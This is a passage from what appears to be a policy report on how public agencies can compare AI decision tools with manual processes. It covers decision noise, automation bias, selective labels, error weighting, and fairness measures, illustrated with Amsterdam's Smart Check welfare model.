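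Baselines for the manual process also go out of date. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) reports that US immigration judges granted asylum in more than half of cases early in the Biden administration and in 5.5 percent in June 2026. About 38 percent of the judges serving in late 2024 have since left or lost their jobs, and most who stayed have become stricter. A model compared with 2022 decisions would look harsh or lenient mainly because the court has changed, so staff and AI should decide the same cases in the same period.

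### How much officials disagree

TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) reports that one judge in the San Francisco immigration court granted asylum in 97.1 percent of cases over about six years, while another granted it in 4.8 percent. In New York, judges' grant rates ranged from 2.6 to 92.4 percent. Part of the gap exists because judges see different mixes of nationalities and some applicants have no lawyer. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, adjusted for such differences in a 2008 analysis. In 14 of 19 courts, people making one of the two main kinds of asylum claim were still at least four times as likely to succeed before the most lenient judge as before the strictest.

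Appeals over disability benefits show a similar spread. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Administrative Law Judges with the Highest and Lowest Allowance Rates* (2025) covers 1,062 judges, who allowed 57 percent of claims on average. Their rates ranged from 6 to 95 percent, and two judges in the same office had rates of 91 and 21 percent. After adjusting for differences between claimants, judges and offices, GAO (2017) estimated that a typical claim's chance of success could vary by as much as 46 percentage points depending on the judge.

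The inspector general cautions that an unusual rate does not prove that a judge's decisions are wrong. For most of the 24 judges with the most extreme rates, the body that reviews appeals upheld more than 70 percent of the decisions it checked. But that body checks whether substantial evidence supports a decision and whether the judge made a legal error, so it could uphold opposite decisions by two judges on the same claim.

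A noise audit avoids the problem of different caseloads by giving many people identical files. Becker's Hospital Review's *The ironically quiet threat plaguing organizations* reports that at one insurance company, underwriters' prices for the same policy differed by a median of 55 percent, and claims adjusters' payouts for the same claim differed by 43 percent. The Next Big Idea Club's *Noise* describes a study of criminal sentencing in which the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years.

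strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* explains three sources of such variation. Some people are stricter than others across the board (level noise), people react differently to particular cases (pattern noise), and the same person may decide the same case differently on another day (occasion noise). Giving several officers the same files reveals the first two. To measure occasion noise, the agency has to slip some files back in weeks later. It should also submit files to a language model more than once, because these models can give different answers to the same question.

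An agency that can't spare staff for this can learn something from its records. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model on each bail judge's decisions in Harris County, Texas, and found that judges sometimes treated similar defendants substantially differently. Records leave out what a judge noticed in the courtroom, so this method can identify cases worth re-examining but can't show who was right.

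### Four results to compare

With a baseline in hand, the agency should run four versions of the work on the same cases:

- staff alone
- AI alone
- staff using the AI
- a simple rule, such as flagging any claim where the stated income differs from tax records by more than a set amount

The agency would usually put the third version into service. The others show where any improvement comes from.

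A trial in Colorado shows how an incomplete comparison can mislead. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model that drafts follow-up questions to people claiming unemployment benefits and their former employers. Eight adjudicators worked through past claims, using the tool in alternate weeks. Quality reviewers then compared pairs of drafts without knowing who or what had written them. When the model's own drafts were paired with the questions the state had originally sent, reviewers preferred the model's in 54 percent of comparisons and the state's in 31 percent. All eight adjudicators called the tool useful.

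Adjudicators working without the tool also beat the original questions, by 56 percent to 26, and giving them the tool did not measurably improve their drafts or save time. An agency that had compared the tool only with the original questions might have bought it. The researchers suggest that the participants may have been unusually skilled, that they had no backlog to clear, or that they took more care because they were being studied. Any of these would make the AI look better than it is in a comparison with old records. The tool may still help new staff in a crisis. Two adjudicators who said it often gave them new ideas wrote better drafts with it and caught up with their colleagues, though two people are too few to base a plan on.

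The Los Angeles researchers found clearer benefits. They gave 66 law students court files to check, half of them with an AI assistant that highlighted the passages behind each recommendation. With the assistant, average accuracy on each requirement rose by 5.3 percentage points and the time taken fell by about a quarter. The assistant alone was more accurate than unaided students on all seven requirements, and students using it were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone on six. The biggest gains came on tasks where checking an answer is much faster than finding it, such as identifying the date of the last payment in about 55 pages of documents. In Colorado, by contrast, rewriting drafts took up the time staff might have saved.

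Neither trial included a simple rule, which an agency can often run for almost nothing. *Street-Level AI* (2025) shows why one belongs in the comparison. Its language models ranked homeless households for help, and the rankings had little, no or in some cases negative correlation with the scoring systems that agencies already use. Those systems may be poor, so the disagreement doesn't prove the models wrong. But the models were also inconsistent unless they received a risk estimate from a conventional statistical model. An agency could therefore buy a language model when the benefit comes from the older statistical model.

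### Whether staff catch the AI's mistakes

Plans for AI in government often rely on a person to check its output. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer over contrary evidence, can weaken that safeguard. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) measured this bias among 125 caseworkers at Los Angeles nonprofits who help people apply for food assistance. The caseworkers answered 45 hard multiple-choice questions about the rules. Some worked alone, and others saw chatbot suggestions that the researchers had deliberately made right or wrong.

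Caseworkers working alone got 49 percent right. With a chatbot that was right at least 96 percent of the time, they got 76 percent. To study the harm from mistakes, the researchers looked at the 35 questions on which some participants had seen a wrong suggestion:

| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 | 38% right | 73% | 18.5% |
| The 4 easy ones | 75% right | 85% | 30% |

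A chatbot has to be more accurate to help on the easy questions than on the full set. Across all 35 questions, a correct suggestion adds about 35 points and a wrong one removes about 20, so the chatbot helps on balance if it is right more than 36 percent of the time. On the easy questions, a correct suggestion adds about 10 points and a wrong one removes 45, so the chatbot has to be right more than 81 percent of the time. The estimate for easy questions is rough because there were only four, but it suggests that an agency should offer a chatbot for unfamiliar problems and be wary of using it for rules that staff already know.

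The caseworkers could not tell accurate chatbots from inaccurate ones. Their ratings of a chatbot's accuracy had a correlation of just 0.04 with its true accuracy, and they followed its suggestions about 70 percent of the time however accurate it was. Because they also ignored good advice, caseworkers with a perfectly accurate chatbot got only 65 percent of the hardest questions right. The Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that in a separate 14-week live trial, caseworkers tended to use the chatbot less over time.

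Other experiments found less deference. In Colorado, adjudicators sent the AI's draft unchanged only 22 percent of the time, and reviewers preferred the edited versions. The Los Angeles students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public switched to an AI's wrong answer in 9 percent of trials, and cadets at the US Military Academy did so in 3.9 percent. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the tasks. Studies of experts working in their own field found weak effects or none.

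The food-assistance result only partly fits that pattern. The participants were experienced caseworkers, but they covered many programmes, only 4 percent called themselves very familiar with the material, and more than a third failed an attention check. Staff may defer most when they are tired or outside their specialism, which is also when an agency most wants to help them. Effort also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer of an AI's errors when doing so took extra work.

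The design of an AI tool can help people make the right decision despite its errors. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested "evaluative AI", which sets out evidence for and against possible answers, on people choosing which law some online content had broken. When the AI was wrong, people using evaluative AI picked the right law 28 percentage points more often than people who saw a conventional AI explanation.

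An agency can measure how much its staff defer to AI by planting known errors in the AI's output during a trial on closed cases. It should also give the same cases to other staff working without AI, because deferring does harm only when staff would have been right on their own.

### When the agency learns only about the cases it acted on

The comparisons so far depend on someone being able to work out the right answer for every case. But a fraud office learns the right answer mainly for the claims it investigates. Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail as an example. If a judge jails a defendant until trial, nobody finds out whether that person would have turned up to court or committed a crime if released.

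In the earlier example, an office has 10,000 claims, of which 100 are faulty. If staff investigate 500 claims and find 60 of the faulty ones, the office's records will list those 60 as faulty, and the other 40 will look sound. Judged against those records, a new model that found the 40 would appear to have raised 40 false alarms, while one that copied the staff's choices would look excellent. Testing only on the 500 investigated claims does not solve this, because 12 percent of them are faulty, compared with 1 percent of all claims.

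Retraining can make the problem worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a simple mathematical example in which a model accepts only one type of applicant, and those applicants all do well. Each retraining makes the model more confident in its rule. The training data never include outcomes for rejected applicants, so retraining cannot correct the rule.

In a 2018 study, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues partly got around the problem in New York City's bail courts by using differences in how lenient judges were. Suppose cases reach judges more or less at random, and a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants while a strict one releases 80. The researchers know which of the 90 went on to offend or miss court. They use a model to pick the 10 riskiest for hypothetical jailing, then compare the other 80 with the 80 the strict judge released. If fewer of the model's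 80 offended or missed court, the model chose better than the strict judge.

The study found that the strictest judges did not jail only the riskiest defendants. According to the Blog of the APA's *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (2023), by following the model they could have made the resulting reduction in crime 75.8 percent larger while jailing the same number of people, or kept the same reduction while jailing only 48.2 percent as many. But the method cannot test a model that would release people whom even the lenient judges jailed. It also needs cases to reach officials roughly at random, which a benefits office can arrange if it assigns claims by rota.

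Another remedy is to report a range for the share of flags that are right. Suppose a new model flags 400 of the office's claims. Staff had already investigated 150 of those and found 50 faulty, but never investigated the other 250. The share of flags that are right could be anything from 50 in 400 (12.5 percent) to 300 in 400 (75 percent). To narrow this range, the office can check a random sample of all the claims that staff never investigated, which is far more useful here than a better model. Suppose the office estimates from the sample that those claims contain about 40 faults in total. Then at most about 90 of the 400 flags can be right, and the top of the range falls to about 22.5 percent.

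*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out two conditions that justify a single figure. First, among cases that look the same in the records, those that staff selected must not differ systematically from the rest. Second, every kind of case must have had some chance of selection. The first condition fails if an official acted on something that wasn't in the file, such as a claimant's manner in an interview.

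Sometimes nobody can find out the missing outcome. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies neurological patients whose chances of recovery can't be known because of an earlier treatment decision. It scores a model against known outcomes where they exist, and separately against experts' estimates for the other patients. An agency can do the same, as long as it doesn't combine the two results into one accuracy figure.

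### Weighing errors by how much harm they do

A misspelt address and a wrongly stopped pension each count as one error. The Los Angeles researchers graded the defects in their cases by consequence, and the grades change how good their assistant looks:

| What the court should do about the defect | Defects in the trial | Unaided students caught | Students with AI caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse judgment | 11 | 73% | 82% |
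| Reduce the amount | 18 | 61% | 94% |
| Require a correction | 44 | 86% | 89% |

In the most serious category, 9 of 11 defects were found with the assistant and 8 without it. The trial gives good evidence that the assistant improves overall accuracy, but almost none about whether it prevents the worst mistakes.

An agency can combine the grades by giving each a weight. Suppose staff make 500 errors in 10,000 cases, of which 490 delay a payment and 10 wrongly stop one. A model makes 300 errors in the same number of cases, of which 260 delay a payment and 40 wrongly stop one. If a wrongful stop counts as *w* delays, the staff's total harm is 490 + 10*w* and the model's is 260 + 40*w*. The two are equal when *w* is about 7.7. Anyone who thinks a wrongful stop is more than eight times as bad as a delay should prefer the staff, even though the model makes 40 percent fewer errors. People who can't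 agree on an exact weight may still agree on whether it is above or below eight.

The weights given to errors should reflect how those errors affect people. In 2013, Michigan introduced a system to detect fraudulent unemployment claims. According to Magesh and colleagues, it falsely accused more than 20,000 people, some of whom faced fines of up to $100,000. Counting each accusation as one misclassified claim would miss most of the harm.

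### Scattered and repeated errors

Two processes can make the same number of equally serious errors and still differ in how dangerous they are. Suppose staff and a model each get 5 percent of 10,000 cases wrong. The staff's 500 errors are scattered, while the model misreads foreign documents, which 1,000 of the applicants have:

| Applicants | Staff errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 with foreign documents | about 50 (5%) | 500 (50%) |
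| 9,000 others | about 450 (5%) | 0 |

Half the people with foreign documents would get the wrong decision, and the overall error rate would not show this. The difference between staff and the model grows when people have to reapply. If staff errors are independent, the chance that staff wrongly decide the same person's case four times in a row is about 1 in 160,000, but the model may reject the same 500 people every time. Another officer will usually correct a colleague's error on appeal, whereas running the model again will probably repeat its mistake.

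An agency can fix repeated errors all at once when it finds their cause, whereas no single change would fix 500 unrelated errors. Human errors can also follow a pattern. For example, a judge who refuses nearly all asylum claims puts every applicant they hear at risk of a wrongful refusal, although other applicants may get a different judge.

To find repeated errors, the agency has to break down its results by features such as document type, language and application channel, and look at the groups with the worst results as well as the average. Whether those groups are also legally protected is a question of fairness, which needs separate measures.

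### What standard AI should have to meet

Supporters of AI complain that critics expect it to be perfect while accepting much worse from people. *Algorithm v. Algorithm* (Coglianese and Lai, 2022) argues that digital algorithms should be judged by whether they work better than the "human algorithms" officials already follow, but it would still require agencies to demonstrate the improvement case by case. *Governing by Algorithm?* (Sunstein, 2022) adds that algorithms can remove noise and reduce some biases, though they can also learn discrimination from their data. The asylum and disability figures support the complaint that AI is held to a higher standard than people. An agency that rejects a model for making errors, without measuring its own, may be protecting a process in which outcomes depend more on which judge hears a case than on its facts.

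But being no worse than a bad manual process is a poor defence of an AI tool. Calo and Citron argue in *The Automated Administrative State* that agencies owe their legitimacy to public faith in their expertise. An agency that defends software by saying its staff were also unreliable gives people little reason to trust its expertise. People are also entitled to a correct decision, even if the office has usually got such decisions wrong. The Los Angeles audit suggests that the court may issue more than a thousand wrong debt judgments a year, and a tool that was only as accurate would keep producing them.

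Both sides have a point, and an agency can hold AI to both standards. The system should do better than the manual process and keep serious errors below a limit that the agency sets from its legal duties, regardless of how well its staff perform. If neither staff nor AI can meet that limit, the agency should fix the process before automating it.

The agency should also compare AI with a better-run manual process. In Los Angeles, students without AI rejected more defective cases than the court had, probably helped by a written checklist and a limit of ten minutes per case. Spending six more minutes on each of 30,000 requests a year would take 3,000 hours, or the work of about two full-time staff. An AI tool for that court should have to do better than hiring those staff on both cost and results.

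## Comparing fairness with the manual process

An agency can break down its errors by nationality, sex or age, as it can by document type, to see whether they affect some groups more than others. The results can be hard to interpret because several reasonable measures of fairness may give conflicting results for the same system. The staff the system would replace may also treat groups unequally, in ways nobody has measured. Amsterdam faced both problems when it built Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications, and it disclosed enough about the model for outsiders to study what happened.

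### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reviews every welfare application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants to city hall or visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to a city adviser's figures in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, an algorithm to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants but reject a larger share of those it investigated, according to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by the investigative journalism group Lighthouse Reports. It also wanted to avoid bias against vulnerable groups and outperform its caseworkers. It projected savings of €2.4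 million a year.

The model used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses, to calculate a risk score. It flagged applications that scored above 0.56. The designers left out sex, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because these can indicate a person's ethnicity. Removing such inputs often fails to remove bias. *The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022) gives the example of a school that drops nationality from its admissions model but keeps postcode, and still rejects nearly all foreign applicants.

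The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, so it faced the selective-labels problem. City staff had judged more than half of those cases worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 percent of people on benefits. The city admitted that these judgements were partly subjective.

It then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-investigated the applications the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30 percent more often than citizens, and men 14 percent more often than women. It wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. Many agencies would never have found these disparities. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged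 vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

### Four measures of the same model

Each application in such a test has one of four results. Correct flags are true positives (TP), false alarms are false positives (FP), and misses are false negatives (FN). True negatives (TN) are sound applications that the model leaves alone. Lighthouse Reports used these counts to compare the first version of Smart Check on four measures:

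| Measure | Formula | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | (TP + FP) / all | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Share of flags that were wrong (false discovery rate) | FP / (TP + FP) | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants (false positive share) | FP / all | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who had done nothing wrong (false positive rate) | FP / (FP + TN) | 43.88% | 25.86% |

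A non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong had a 44 percent chance of being flagged, compared with 26 percent for a Dutch applicant. But a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. A critic could therefore call the model biased against non-Dutch applicants, and its designer could reply that its flags on them were more often correct.

Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. It rejected the false discovery rate as too concerned with the model's efficiency.

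The figures also reveal the base rates. Among non-Dutch applicants, false alarms made up 17.68 percent of everyone and 43.88 percent of those with sound applications. Sound applications must therefore have been 17.68 / 43.88, or about 40 percent of the total, and the other 60 percent had the label "worth investigating". The same calculation for Dutch applicants (13.70 / 25.86) gives 53 percent sound and 47 percent worth investigating. Per 1,000 applicants in each group, the results were roughly:

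| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Worth investigating, and flagged (TP) | 354 | 209 |
| Worth investigating, but missed (FN) | 243 | 261 |
| Sound, but flagged (FP) | 177 | 137 |
| Sound, and left alone (TN) | 226 | 393 |

### Why the measures conflict

Suppose the model had worked as well for Dutch applicants as it did for non-Dutch applicants, finding 59 percent of the faulty applications with a third of its flags wrong. Among 1,000 Dutch applicants, it would have found 278 of the 470 faulty applications and raised 139 false alarms. That is 26 percent of the 530 sound Dutch applications, far below the 44 percent for non-Dutch applicants. The difference in base rates is therefore enough to produce the gap. Because more of the non-Dutch applications are faulty, the model finds more faulty ones and raises more false alarms, which fall on fewer people with sound applications.

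The general relationship, with *p* for a group's base rate and the miss rate for the share of faulty applications that the model misses, is:

false positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × false discovery rate / (1 − false discovery rate) × (1 − miss rate)

According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that, in any system that sorts people into two classes, two groups with different base rates but the same false discovery rate and miss rate must have different false positive rates. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) states that all three error rates can match across groups only if the base rates are equal or the system separates the two classes perfectly.

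*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) covers systems that produce a score instead of a yes or no. A score is calibrated if it means the same thing in every group. For example, 60 percent of the people who score 0.6 in each group have faulty applications. A calibrated score cannot have the same average in two groups with different rates of faulty applications. In Amsterdam's data, it would average 0.60 for non-Dutch applicants and 0.47 for Dutch ones.

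The mathematics rules out equality on all the fairness measures at once, but a badly built model can often be improved on several of them together. As a model approaches perfect accuracy, for example, false alarms and misses disappear in both groups, and only the difference in the share flagged remains. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the conflict when it writes that reducing bias on one definition will always increase it on another.

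An agency can also equalise some measures by treating groups differently. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives an example with base rates of 50 and 30 percent, where a lower threshold for the second group brings both false positive rates to 26.9 percent. Two people with the same score may then get different decisions because of their group, which many people would call unfair and may be illegal. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) shows that a tool's scores can sometimes be calibrated while its recommendations have equal error rates, because the two requirements apply to different outputs.

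The dispute became prominent through COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica correctly objected that the tool's errors fell unequally on Black and white defendants. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) recounts how the company behind COMPAS showed in reply that its scores were nonetheless calibrated.

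Which fairness measure matters most depends on the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests equal false positive rates for decisions to jail people, since each false positive is a person held who would not have offended. For a screening test that leads only to a second look, it suggests equal miss rates. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), however, argues against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness at all. It notes that base rates in criminal justice differ far more between men and women than between any racial groups, so someone who insists on equal rates by race has to say how the rates should compare by sex.

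Amsterdam chose to compare the false positive share, the percentage of all applicants in a group who are wrongly flagged for investigation. This share can be equal across groups even when honest applicants in one group are more likely to be wrongly flagged. If the model wrongly flagged 14 percent of all applicants in each group, it would count as fair by the city's measure. But only 40 percent of non-Dutch applications were sound, so an honest non-Dutch applicant would have a 35 percent chance of being wrongly flagged, compared with 26 percent for an honest Dutch applicant.

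### When the labels are biased too

These calculations treat the labels as the truth, but the labels came from staff judgement. If investigators had been quicker to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, the data would show a higher base rate for that group even if its applications were just as sound. The model would learn to flag non-Dutch applicants more often, and the test would count many of those flags as correct.

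A small amount of bias in how staff labelled applications would be enough to undermine the designer's defence of the model. Per 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, the model made 354 flags that count as correct. If 33 of these, fewer than one in ten, were sound applications that staff had mislabelled, the false discovery rate for non-Dutch applicants would rise from 33 percent to about 40 percent. This would equal the rate for Dutch applicants, assuming staff had judged the Dutch applications correctly.

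No fairness measure can correct this. An agency needs better labels, for instance from reviewers who judge each file without seeing the applicant's name or nationality.

### What the comparison with staff showed

While building the model, Amsterdam also tested its caseworkers for bias, which Pulitzer Center says agencies rarely do before they install such a system. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, whereas the model was more likely to wrongly flag men and people without Dutch nationality. Overall, Lighthouse Reports found the first model more biased against vulnerable groups than the manual process.

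The city tried to correct the model by reweighting its training data. Among past cases that staff had judged worth investigating, it gave less weight to applicants with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. It did the reverse among cases judged sound. This made the two groups' records more alike, so inputs that indicate nationality were less useful to the model. After reweighting, the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants were almost equal. In the city's tests, the model was also 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications that needed a closer look.

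The correction substantially widened the gap in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, and the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and people without children. Amsterdam did not see the gap for parents because it had not checked their results. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that a model could look fair to migrants as a group and still be unfair to migrant women.

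A more recent Dutch case shows why staff need the same scrutiny when no model is involved. *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the benefits agency UWV compared 1,682 files from its fraud unit by surname. In the region that includes Amsterdam, people with non-Dutch surnames made up 44 percent of the files but received 74 percent of the fines. They received 3.6 times as many fines per person as people with Dutch surnames. In a southern district, where the analysis covered fewer files, the ratio was 4.4.

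The UWV figures resemble the share flagged, the first of the four measures, so they do not show how many fines were undeserved. The analysts recommended further research. The agency's board had known the results since December 2025, but the agency never did the research. The minister for social affairs called for an investigation in October 2026, after journalists obtained the documents.

### How the live pilot lost its comparison

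Smart Check screened live applications from June to August 2023, according to Lighthouse Reports, though the city's register dates the pilot from April to July. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely than theirs to identify a faulty application. It also wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, so its bias had reversed since the first test.

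In the pilot, the model disadvantaged the same two groups that caseworkers had disadvantaged earlier. Lighthouse Reports says the city could no longer tell whether the model treated women better or worse than caseworkers would have that summer, because the model had fully replaced manual screening. The city could compare the pilot with caseworkers' earlier results, but any difference might come from a change in who was applying.

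Accounts of the pilot conflict on this point. Pulitzer Center says a person reviewed each application alongside the model. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the model labelled each application and an enforcement officer then checked whether the flagged ones deserved investigation, which may explain the conflict. Such a check identifies false alarms, but it does not show whom a caseworker would have flagged without the model.

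Chance may also explain part of the reversal. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10 percent of the men (about 80) and 12.2 percent of the women (about 98). Even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women, a gap at least this large would appear in about one pilot in six. If the model wrongly flagged 20 percent of the men instead, the same relative gap would appear by chance in only about one pilot in thirty.

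Lighthouse Reports could not establish why performance fell. It thinks the threshold was too low, because faulty applications were much more common in the training data than among real applicants. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags but might not have removed the new bias. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists had to rely on the city to run their tests. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

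Some of the team wanted another 12 months to improve the model. In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council he was stopping the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a model with such bias. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

Stopping was reasonable because the pilot showed that the model had failed at its main task, reducing needless investigations. But the city went back to a manual process that its own tests had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on bias among its staff and then postponed it several times. In a 2024 letter to the council (City of Amsterdam, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*),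 Groot Wassink announced a pilot that would add random checks to the ones staff make when something looks suspicious. If checks based on suspicion find faults in one group no more often than random checks do, staff's suspicion of that group is probably misplaced.

### What people who receive benefits think

Amsterdam consulted the people Smart Check would affect and then went ahead over their objections. Its Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients, advocates and others, persuaded the city to drop several inputs, including age. In March 2022 the council asked the city to abandon the experiment, arguing that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. The project's manager attributed the opposition partly to emotion and fear of another scandal like the one over childcare benefits.

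Surveys suggest that welfare recipients are more sceptical of AI than other people are, and that other people underestimate this. For *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) surveyed 3,249 people in the United States and Britain. Two of their three surveys asked people to choose between a public servant and a faster AI program that wrongly rejected more claims, on a scale from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI).

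On average, Americans would accept about 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections to get a decision a week sooner, and Britons about 5 points. Benefit claimants scored about 6 points lower than others in both countries. When the British survey offered an AI that was exactly as fast and accurate as staff, people still slightly preferred staff, with an average of 45.

The researchers also asked people to guess the other group's answers. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to use AI by 6.4 points in the United States and by 4.2 points in Britain, where the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. British claimants guessed non-claimants' answers almost correctly. Non-claimants who knew claimants personally did not guess measurably better, so an official who feels sure of what claimants want should still ask them.

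In the third survey, participants chose between pairs of AI programs. Claimants gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants did, and gave accuracy slightly less weight. Governments advertise faster decisions more than any other benefit, but the people who would receive those decisions may value speed less than others do. Telling British participants that claimants could appeal to a human had no statistically significant effect on their preferences, although appeals may matter for other reasons.

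A 6-point gap on a 100-point scale is modest, and the choices were hypothetical. Participants also considered extra errors in general, not errors that fall on one group, and weren't told how biased the staff might be. The surveys show that an average of public opinion can hide what recipients want, but not how recipients would view a tool that was fairer than caseworkers. *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), the Max Planck Society's summary of the study, recommends involving vulnerable groups in developing such systems.

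Some opponents would reject even a fairer tool. Amnesty International wants governments to be banned from using risk-profiling algorithms and agencies to stop using them now, according to van Trigt's *Amnesty International* (2026). Equal false positive rates will not persuade someone who thinks the state should not profile welfare applicants.

### Running a fair comparison

If the agency goes ahead, it should choose its fairness measure and the groups it will check before it sees any results, and publish both with its reasons. Amsterdam's handbook recommends starting with who could be harmed and how, then choosing the measure that captures that harm. For intrusive investigations, this would often be the false positive rate. For an offer of extra help, it would more likely be the miss rate, because the people harmed are those who needed help and didn't get it. The agency should report the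 other measures too, so it notices when improving one makes another worse.

The agency's findings can depend on which groups it compares. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audited five years of records from Barcelona's public employment service, where analysts search a commercial platform and draw up shortlists for employers. Men and women did equally well overall, but for mid-salary jobs women reached the shortlist 79 percent as often as men, just below the 80 percent that US regulators use as a warning sign. The audit also found no candidates aged 55 or over, although they make up 15.6 percent of the city's workforce. Comparing error rates could not have revealed this gap, because the system had no candidates in that age group to calculate an error rate for.

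No agency can check every combination of characteristics. Five yes-or-no characteristics produce 32 groups, so 1,600 applications would average 50 per group, with perhaps a handful of false alarms in each. The agency has to give priority to the combinations that claimants and advocates worry about most, and say which groups were too small to judge. It also needs legal advice, because a model can pass all four fairness measures and still be unlawful. Eindhoven University of Technology's *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026) finds that lawyers and data scientists are often unsure how far such measures overlap with the legal test for discrimination.

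Governments should apply the same fairness test to staff and the model, on the same applications, and reviewers shouldn't know whether a person or the model raised each flag. Staff also have to record their decisions for the comparison to work. In Barcelona, analysts kept no record of the keywords they searched for or why they left someone off a shortlist, so the auditors could not trace how each stage contributed to the gaps.

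During the pilot, the agency should randomly assign some applications to caseworkers working without the model. If the model had screened 800 of Amsterdam's 1,600 applications and caseworkers the other 800, the city could have compared the two over the same months and on similar applicants. Chance differences would have been harder to rule out with smaller groups, so the pilot might have needed to run longer. Reviewers should also check a random sample of unflagged applications from both groups, because otherwise the agency won't learn what the model and the caseworkers missed. They can do this from the paperwork, as a quality check that cannot delay a payment or lead to a home visit.

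Finally, the agency has to keep repeating the test on live cases. Smart Check passed the city's fairness test after reweighting but failed it within months of going live. Gaps can also shrink without anyone correcting a model. In Barcelona, the difference between men's and women's chances of reaching a shortlist fell from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so the results of an audit in either year would have been inaccurate for the other.

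## Designing a pilot that can change the decision

A pilot is worth running only if some possible result would change what the agency does next. The agency has to decide in advance which results would lead it to expand, hold or stop, and then collect enough evidence to tell those results apart. HM Treasury's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in July 2025, notes that evaluators have measured the impact of few AI projects so far. It says many will probably need more thorough evaluation than ordinary projects of the same size, because the technology is untested and carries unusual risks.

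### Four stages of testing

Suppose an office decides 2 million benefit claims a year and its staff get 5 percent of them wrong. It wants to know whether staff would do at least as well with an AI system that recommends a decision on each claim. The office can find out in four stages, each exposing more people to the system's mistakes than the one before.

The office first runs the system on closed cases for which reviewers have established the right answers. Mistakes at this stage harm nobody, and the office can include as many rare and difficult files as it likes, so this is the best time to look for repeated faults such as misread foreign documents. The results may overstate how well the system will perform, because closed files are usually complete and the rules or the mix of claimants may have changed since. The system can move to the next stage if its error rate is within the limits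 the office has set and it doesn't perform badly enough on any type of case to be ruled out.

In the second stage, a silent run, the system processes new claims but staff don't see its recommendations. The office learns how well the system performs on these claims, whether its answers arrive in time and how often the data feed breaks. It does not learn how staff would respond to the recommendations, including the wrong ones. Before going live, the office needs evidence that the system still performs well on current claims, a working complaints process and a rehearsed procedure for switching the system off.

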